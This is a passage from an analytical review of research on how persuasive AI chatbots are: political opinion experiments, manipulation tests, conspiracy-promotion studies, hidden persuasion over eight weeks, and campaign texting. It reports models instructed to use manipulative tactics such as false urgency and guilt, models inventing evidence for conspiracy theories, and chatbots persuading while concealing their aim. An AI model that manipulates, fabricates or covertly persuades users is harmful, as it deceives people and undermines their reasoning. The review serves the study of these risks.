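The experiments also don't cover speech. A voice, a face or a reputation might make a human more persuasive, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A convincing voice might help an AI too, but the AI would lose some of its advantage in speed, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a few seconds.

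Each participant also heard only one side. In a real dispute, a rival with an equally good chatbot might cancel much of the effect, so a large advantage over humans would matter most where only one side had the better system, or where the other side didn't know anyone was making the case.

Being much better than the best human also means less in persuasion than in chess, where a program far stronger than the world champion wins almost every game. Even the best human persuaders don't change people's views much, so an AI can be twice as persuasive as an expert and still leave most people roughly where they were. Someone who rates a proposal at 20 out of 100 and moves up by the AI's average of about 13 points ends up at about 33, and would still vote against it.

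The results therefore support the claim that an AI can be more persuasive than any human, at least in text, but not yet the further claim that it could persuade almost anyone it needed to. The people in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds and had to decide on the spot. A minister given the same 37 claims could take a week to consider them and ask someone who disagrees with the AI to review them.

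## Whether AI persuades by exploiting psychological weaknesses

AI's advantage over human persuaders was correlated with the number of factual claims it made. Most people are more likely to picture a manipulative AI as one that works out someone's personality and exploits their fears or biases. The difference matters for deciding what to do about persuasive AI, because a chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness wrongs them even if its conclusion is right, while one that tells people true things they didn't know may help them.

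### Facts and psychological techniques

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of how AI persuades, in which they trained a model to predict changes of opinion. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked to one of 19 language models that argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

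| Change to the AI | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp |
| Training it with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 pp |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing the replies with the highest predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 pp |
| Replacing GPT-4o with a later version that had different post-training | 3.5 pp |

Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. Personal information increased an effect of 8.5 points by only about 5%.

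Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect helped weaker models most. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. The team also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no significant difference.

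The best evidence about the role of psychology comes from the instructions given to the models. Each model received one of eight sets, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. Some models were instructed to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed, to connect the position to the listener's own values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"). The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. If AI persuaded mainly by playing on people's psychology, one of the psychological strategies should have worked best.

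This result shows what language models could do with these techniques in early 2025, in short chats with strangers. Deep canvassing, in which human canvassers hold long conversations with people on their doorsteps, has durably reduced prejudice. Being listened to may have less effect when the listener is a machine.

When told to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. As in the later experiments against debaters, the researchers did not randomise the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise,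 with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But it rated only 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims accurate when the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

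Hackenburg and colleagues looked at the conversations that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, which is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about one.

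The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of the search for more material. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, AIs that made more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

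### Messages tailored to personality

The small effect of personal information would have surprised many people in 2017. That year, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, a study of Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. They used the pages people liked to infer whether they were extraverted or open to new experiences. An extravert might see a cosmetics advertisement about dancing in a crowd, and an introvert one about quiet beauty. Advertisements that matched people's personalities brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

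Those percentages are increases in very small numbers. If ten people in 100,000 buy a product after seeing an advertisement, a 50% increase makes that 15. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic problem in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw which advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond. The people who saw matching advertisements may therefore have differed from those who saw mismatched ones, and the experiments can't separate that difference from the effect of the match.

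The consultancy Cambridge Analytica made personality targeting notorious. It obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly without the users' knowledge, and worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. It boasted of targeting voters by personality, but no public evidence shows that this changed many votes. In 2020, after a long investigation, the UK's Information Commissioner found that the company's methods were mostly standard and that it had not worked on the EU referendum beyond some initial enquiries. Campaign advertisements in 2016 had small and uniform effects, so personality targeting is unlikely to have achieved much.

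Language models can write a separate message for every reader, which has made tailoring much cheaper. Studies of whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive have had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues found that messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant overall advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to readers' demographics and politics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such results differ partly because researchers define personalisation differently.

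In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a model's replies. They gave some models the listener's initial rating and their written reason for it. They trained others on conversations that came with nine further facts about the listener, including age, education, party and trust in AI. They also used all this information to predict which reply would work best. The 95% interval for the average gain, 0.2 to 0.6 points, excludes zero, so personalisation probably helps, but no method added more than a point.

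### How often an AI manipulates, and whether it works

Researchers can also test manipulation by telling an AI to do it. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investments or a choice between two health supplements. The researchers gave one version of the AI a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics to pursue that goal. They gave another version the same kind of goal, but told it not to deceive anyone and did not mention the tactics. The control group read slanted information cards.

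A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% from the other version. So an AI with a goal will sometimes manipulate people even when nobody has asked it to. The exact rates are uncertain because the second model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones.

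How often the AI used the tactics is weak evidence of how well they worked. The table shows the share of people who changed sides, among those who started on the opposite side to the AI or the cards. The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
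| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the AI used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate as it did without that instruction. It also won over three more people in 100, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Without the instruction, the AI kept most of its advantage over the cards.

The health results are an exception, since the manipulative version persuaded 14 more people in every 100. However, the other version seems to have been unusually dull on this topic. Participants gave it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and more than 4 for both versions on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the AI stick too closely to its script. Across all topics and measures, the manipulative version did significantly better in three of 12 comparisons,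 all of which concerned beliefs rather than what people signed up for or paid.

People changed their minds more in conversations where the AI blamed an out-group or cast doubt on institutions and the media, and less where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and the tactics may not have caused the difference. For example, an AI may appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting.

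Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even if it doesn't change their minds. A developer who counted only changed minds would miss this harm, but counting only manipulative tactics might lead them to approve an AI that misled people calmly and politely. Results from one country also may not hold elsewhere, since participants in India differed from those in the UK and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

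### Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

If AI persuades mainly through facts, it should struggle to convince people of something false. Conspiracy theories are a useful test. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. But the AI was arguing against the theories, so this result could not show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them.

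*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the first three experiments.

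| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to argue accurately | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as better informed and less adversarial than the one that argued against them, perhaps because it agreed with something they half believed. Truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

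Telling the AI to be accurate cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but barely changed its effect when debunking them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. This suggests that false claims accounted for some of the standard version's persuasiveness.

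This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication did not help on political issues. The results probably differ because a policy such as a higher minimum wage has honest arguments on both sides, so a persuader has little need to lie. Someone defending a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of honest evidence.

An AI could mislead people while saying only true things, by choosing which facts to mention. This practice is called paltering. For example, the US Army sprayed chemical particles over American cities during the Cold War to study how a biological attack might spread. An AI could bring this up in a conversation about "chemtrails", the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from airliners, without adding that it is no evidence about the trails people see today.

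In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. Of the three, Claude had the largest effect with the lowest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models did not resist them.

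People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share of participants willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but no model produced a statistically significant rise by arguing for one. Participants also started out unsure, so these experiments can't show how well an AI would convert someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory.

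### What happens when the AI has no side to argue for

In ordinary use, nobody tells a chatbot which opinion to promote, but it may still influence people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging that influence. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then answer the survey again. The change in their answers indicates what the public might think if it had time to consider the issues properly.

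The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of them discussed some of the proposals with their assigned model, and the rest talked about travel.

Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. This didn't happen in the travel conversations, so chatting with a machine doesn't by itself explain the result. The six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

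Conversations with the AI, however, left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans essentially unchanged, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users more than a political opponent would.

Movement in the same direction is only weak evidence that the AI works in the same way, because a liar and a good teacher could both persuade someone to support solar power. Also, 34 of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and many people may not have had firm views on that. Still, the results make it less likely that these models, when nobody tells them which side to argue, push people towards opinions that informed citizens would reject.

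### More claims than anyone can check

Persuading people with facts seems like the opposite of exploiting a weakness, since people ought to take relevant truths into account. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's opinions shifted in the direction of new information, largely regardless of their party or starting opinion. On this interpretation, AI is persuasive because people know little about most policies and learn something from the conversation.

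But if checking a claim takes two minutes, the 22 claims in one of the most persuasive conversations would take about 45 minutes to check. Most listeners will rely on a rule of thumb, such as assuming that anyone with so much evidence is probably right. The rule works fairly well with people, because someone who can recite 20 statistics about hospital funding has usually studied the subject. A language model can produce 20 statistics about anything, for either side, so the same rule makes listeners overconfident. Exploiting a rule of thumb in this way is manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues' definition.

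A reasonable test is whether the effect would survive if the listener had time to check the claims and learn what the persuader had left out. Costello and colleagues came close to running this test. In their first experiment, after an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation in which an AI told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the first conversation. Much of the first AI's influence therefore depended on claims that people rejected once they learned the truth, although the second AI was also trying to persuade them.

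The result was different for debunking, where belief stayed low in the fourth experiment after any errors the AI had made were corrected. The same technique can therefore count as persuasion in one conversation and manipulation in another, depending on whether the claims are true and whether the AI has selected them fairly. A fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time can test whether the claims are true, but not whether the selection is fair.

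A listener who believes an inaccurate claim is misled whether or not anyone intended to deceive them. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers told only one model to make things up. The others also made inaccurate claims, usually more of them when instructions or training had made them more persuasive.

### What a better model of the person might change

The 0.4-point gain doesn't show how much a persuader could gain from knowing someone well, because the AI in those experiments had at most a rating, a short explanation and nine facts of the sort that appear on a survey form. A personal assistant could have years of someone's messages, searches and purchases. These might reveal which friend they trust on money, which arguments have changed their mind and what they worry about.

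The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of what an AI learns during the conversation, because even the version without personal information could respond to the listener's objections. The 0.4 points therefore measure only the added effect of the extra personal information.

How much tailoring can achieve depends on whether different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one message moves everybody by ten points and another by eight. A persuader should send everyone the first, and knowing about individuals doesn't help. Now suppose the first message moves half the population by 14 points and the other half by two, and the second message does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message gains eight points on average, but choosing the better one for each person gains 14.

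Hackenburg and colleagues think their results favour a world more like the first. But they could measure only differences in response to the messages their models produced. Such an experiment would never detect a message that works on one person in a million because it mentions something only that person would care about.

People differ considerably in how far an AI can move them. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between arguing for and against a conspiracy theory was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move and frequent users were harder to move, while age and political views made no clear difference. These differences would help an AI choose whom to approach, even if it couldn't tailor its message.

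There are also reasons to doubt that a better model of the person would make an AI much more persuasive. Married couples know each other very well and can still disagree about politics for decades. And if people are persuaded mostly by information, much of it will work on anyone who hasn't heard it. But knowing the person could also help an AI choose which information to present. If it knew what someone had already read, it could pick facts that were new to them and cite sources they trusted.

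Researchers could test whether detailed knowledge of a person makes an AI more persuasive by giving it years of messages from each volunteer it tries to persuade, with the volunteer's permission. In the control condition, the AI would get a stranger's messages instead. Existing experiments mostly test how much a short questionnaire helps.

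## Whether the effects last, change behaviour and appear in ordinary life

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to talk to an AI about a topic the researchers had chosen, and asked for their opinion a few minutes later. A campaign, a government or an AI with aims of its own would usually need the new opinion to last until it mattered, and people to act on it. It would also need people to have the conversation without being paid.

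### Arguing for a candidate

Elections are a hard test of persuasion because voters already know the parties, and human campaigners win over hardly anyone in the last two months before a vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. They had also explained their preference in writing, and the chatbot could use this explanation during the roughly six-minute conversation.

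Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Opponents moved more than supporters. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards him.

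About one participant in 25 changed how they said they would vote. Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*, reports one in 21 for the pro-Harris chatbot and one in 35 for the pro-Trump one. These participants only stated an intention, and some may have gone back to their old candidate before polling day.

Lin and colleagues found larger effects in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand told the news agency AFP that opponents moved by up to 10 points and about one person in ten changed their stated vote. The effect also reached double digits in the researchers' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

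The contrast between Massachusetts and the presidential race fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why canvassing fails in general elections. Few people had a settled view on psychedelics or a party label to guide them, whereas almost everyone had already heard a lot about Trump. But Canadian and Polish candidates have party labels too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A month later, about a third of the American effect remained, or roughly one point out of three. In Britain, where the conversations were about policies, Rand told AFP that about half remained after a month. In the later British experiments, only about a seventh remained after five to ten months.

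### Getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions to test whether AI could change behaviour. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Each participant talked to an AI for about seven minutes, either about one of eight petitions or about a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and voting reform. The researchers told the AI to get the person to sign without revealing this aim.

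To sign the petition, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and submit the form. Anyone who didn't finish counted as not having signed. The table shows how much more people did for the cause after talking to the persuasive AI than after the neutral conversation.

| Action | First experiment (8,000 responses) | Second experiment (9,950 responses) |
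|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not tested |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not tested |

The result for clicks was no longer statistically significant without the petition about child poverty, but the other results were fairly consistent across the causes. Together with the donations to Save the Children in the contest with professional canvassers, they make it hard to argue that people only pretend to agree with an AI and then do nothing.

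The AIs that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

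These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight strategies. A result of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

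The results when the AI argued with facts are better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but it gained no more signatures than they did. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 21.2 points when the AI asked people to plan when and how they would act, by 20.6 when it led them through increasingly specific promises, and by 23.7 when it could mix all the strategies.

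This limits the earlier finding that AI persuades mainly with facts, because most of the evidence for that finding concerns opinions. When the AI was trying to get people to sign a petition, techniques from psychology did slightly better. Some of these techniques are close to manipulation. For example, getting someone to make a series of small promises makes refusing feel inconsistent, without giving them a reason to think the petition is right.

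The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it produced signatures mostly among those who already did. Since most of the extra signers probably already approved of the petition, this is only weak evidence that an AI could make people act against their convictions. The effect may still be useful to a campaign, because getting an existing supporter to vote is worth as much as gaining a new one. Likewise, an AI seeking human help might do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents.

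Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all these actions required little of participants, and that they had paid participants for their attention. Signing a petition in the middle of a survey is much easier than changing one's diet or refusing an order at work.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Joshua Kalla, who had worked on the studies of canvassing, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In the experiment that Kalla (2026) describes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people received access to a chatbot for eight weeks. He and his colleagues had registered their plan for the study in advance and assigned people at random to one of three groups:

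- The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

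If the three groups were of equal size, the margin of error on the smaller effect is roughly 0.06 to 0.09 SD. The true effect could therefore be zero or as high as about 0.12 SD. Even 0.12 SD is only a third of the effect of one open conversation, so the main result is probably not due to sampling error.

The result is less clear evidence of how well people resist persuasion, because the average depends both on how often the policy came up and on how far people moved when it did. If it came up with only one user in ten, and each of those users moved by 0.34 SD, the average would be 0.034 SD. The chatbot would then be persuasive but rarely have the chance to argue, and its influence would grow if people began to discuss politics with chatbots more often. But the average would also be 0.034 SD if the policy came up with everyone and each person barely moved, which would mean the chatbot was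 unpersuasive.

The large effect of the open conversation makes the first explanation more plausible, since it shows that argument could change these people's views. Secrecy alone also seems unlikely to explain the difference. The AI in the petition experiments hid its aim too, and it had large effects in seven minutes because the whole conversation was about the petition. A hidden persuader that helps with recipes and spreadsheets, and has to wait for the user to mention economic policy, may have room for only a few sentences of argument.

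Timing may also have contributed. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than any effect the hidden persuader had in the first two weeks.

The chatbot was also more restrained than a determined manipulator would be, because it argued about only one policy, and only when the subject arose. A company that wanted to influence its users could have its chatbot raise the subject itself or slant its summaries of the news, though users might notice and switch to a rival.

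The experiment therefore supports the part of the limited-persuasion view that says opportunities to persuade are scarce in everyday use. It gives less support to the idea that people resist arguments once they hear them. It tests the optimisation view only indirectly, because the researchers told the chatbot what to argue and it was not learning from users' reactions how to influence them.

### The Reddit experiment

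Researchers at the University of Zurich had already tested hidden persuasion in an everyday setting, in an experiment that few people now defend. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a section of the discussion site Reddit where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the users didn't know they were part of an experiment. The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents the project as a response to warnings about malicious use of AI to manipulate public opinion, but the project itself did some of what those warnings describe to Reddit's users without their consent.

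The researchers claimed their AI substantially outperformed human commenters. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university said the findings would not appear in a journal, so the claim never went through ordinary scientific review. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's tactics, says the experiment was discontinued and the researchers who ran it have not been publicly identified.

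Even if the claim is correct, it applies to people who had asked strangers to change their minds. The setting was natural, but these readers were unusually willing to listen, so we can learn little from the experiment about how AI comments would affect someone scrolling past an argument they never asked for.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns had tried using AI to talk to voters before 2026. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes a 2024 congressional candidate in Ohio whose AI made almost 1,000 phone calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer. Some campaigns agreed to buy AI tools only if the public would never find out.

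In the 2026 midterm elections, more campaigns used AI to send text messages. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, using material the campaign has approved. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, describes himself as "pretty against AI" but used one of these systems because he wanted voters to feel heard.

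It is hard to know how many campaigns did this. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Others in the texting business told KERA News that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

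Vector Political, another supplier, reported sending 2.5 million messages in the first half of the year and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It says 5–10% of people reply and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5–2% of the people it contacts have a conversation that long. In a campaign whose results Karthik Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of voters replied. If a fifth of those had a long conversation, that would be about three people in every 1,000.

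These figures come from campaigns and from companies with a commercial interest, and they measure replies, some of which may be angry, rather than changed votes. Only a randomised experiment, like those on canvassing, could show whether the texts win votes.

### Multiplying reach, effect and persistence

A rough calculation shows what such a campaign might achieve if its chatbot were as persuasive as the one in the American election study. Suppose 2% of voters talk to it, which is an assumption at the top of the range that Vector Political's figures imply. If 4% of them switch candidates, as in the study, and a third of those switches last, the share of all voters who change sides is

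0.02 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.00027

or about 0.03%. The table applies the same figures to a million voters and varies only the number who have the conversation.

| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Conversations | Switch at first | Still switched later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 120 | 40 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 800 | about 270 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 10,000 | about 3,300 |

With 2% reach, the 270 lasting switches change the gap between two candidates by about 540 votes in a million.

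Several of these inputs are probably too high. The 4% comes from paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and some of them might have changed their answer anyway. The third that remained after a month refers to the average shift on the 0–100 scale, and the share of vote switches that last could be higher or lower. But if people used the chatbot just before polling day, most of the 800 switches might last until the vote. If one person in ten switched, as in Canada and Poland, there would be 2,000 switches.

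Four per cent divided by three is about one lasting switch per 75 completed conversations, which looks impressive beside Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one voter in 800 for ordinary campaign contact. But many of the voters in their estimate had received only a letter or a phone call, and might never have agreed to a six-minute conversation.

A company whose chatbot people already use could change more minds than the campaign, even with a much smaller effect on each user. If 500,000 out of a million voters used the same assistant, and hidden persuasion changed the position of one in 100 of those users on some policy, 5,000 people would change position. That is more than six times the 800 initial switches from the campaign's chatbot. This assumes that the one-point effect in Kalla's experiment was real and would also appear in other assistants, but the true effect may have been zero.

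### Why nobody can see AI persuasion in election results

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay published two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI out-persuades experts in experiments but argues that this hasn't carried over to the real world. He thinks the effects should be visible by now, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology.

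His main evidence comes from the midterms, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

He also cites covert foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

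Tadepalli attributes the gap to what he calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants in an experiment have agreed to listen and trust the AI by default, while real persuaders have to get strangers to listen. Kalla's results, which appeared nine days later, are much stronger evidence for this point than election results can be.

His claim that participants probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly is less convincing. The American election study included committed Trump and Harris supporters, and the chatbots still moved them, though only by a few points.

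The polling evidence is also weaker than it looks. If chatbots switched 4% of the voters they talked to from one candidate to the other, and the effect didn't fade, they would have to talk to a quarter of the electorate to shift even 1% of all voters. They reached far fewer people than that in 2026. Polls couldn't detect an effect from either a very persuasive chatbot that hardly anyone talks to or an unpersuasive one, so they can't show which kind we have.

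Advertisements are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. The experiments found AI's advantage in conversation, and viewers can't converse with an AI-made video. Republicans might also have lost by more without their advertisements, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons unrelated to persuasion.

The influence operations are somewhat better evidence, because the people behind them were willing to lie. But OpenAI's first report is from 2024, before the models that beat champion debaters existed, and OpenAI can report only the operations it detects. Those operations also relied largely on posts rather than conversations.

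Tadepalli's argument therefore best supports the claim that AI has not yet moved public opinion nearly as much as a careless reading of the experiments would suggest. It is a weaker reason to think that AI can't do so, because the number of people who willingly talk to chatbots about politics could grow quickly.

It also has little bearing on attempts to persuade one particular person. Tadepalli mentions the fear that an AI might convince humans to act on its behalf, but its success would not appear in any poll.

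## Whether changing a social media feed changes political opinions

Social media feeds already have enormous audiences, whereas campaigns have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. To test whether a feed's choice of posts affects users' opinions, researchers have changed real feeds for between a week and six months and then asked the users about politics. Most of the changes had little or no measurable effect, and the clearest shifts in opinion came from experiments on X (formerly Twitter).

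### How a feed scores posts

A feed can rank posts by several predicted responses at once, such as likes, shares and replies. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, which the platform chooses, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ might be the predicted chance of a like, and w₁ the number of points a like is worth.

In an invented example, a like is worth 1 point, a share 5 and a reply 10.

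| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour explains the new bus timetable | 12% | 1% | 1% | 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.27 |
| A stranger mocks the other party's voters | 6% | 2% | 4% | 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.56 |

Half as many people would like the second post, but it scores twice as high because it provokes replies. If all three responses were worth one point, the bus timetable post would score higher, 0.14 to 0.12. Neither set of weights includes politics or hostility, and a reply earns the same 10 points whether it is grateful or furious.

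Platforms change these weights. D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update as giving more weight to active responses and making feeds more personal. In the most engagement-driven version of their own ranking model, a click followed by a highlight raised an article's popularity 101 times as much as a click alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether hostile posts attract more responses, as they do in the example. Stray, Baker and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic posts and attacks on the other side got more engagement (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that on X, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though both got more than posts about other things (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A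 feed that rewards engagement might therefore show people more hostility mainly because it shows them more politics.

### What the algorithm on Twitter and X promoted

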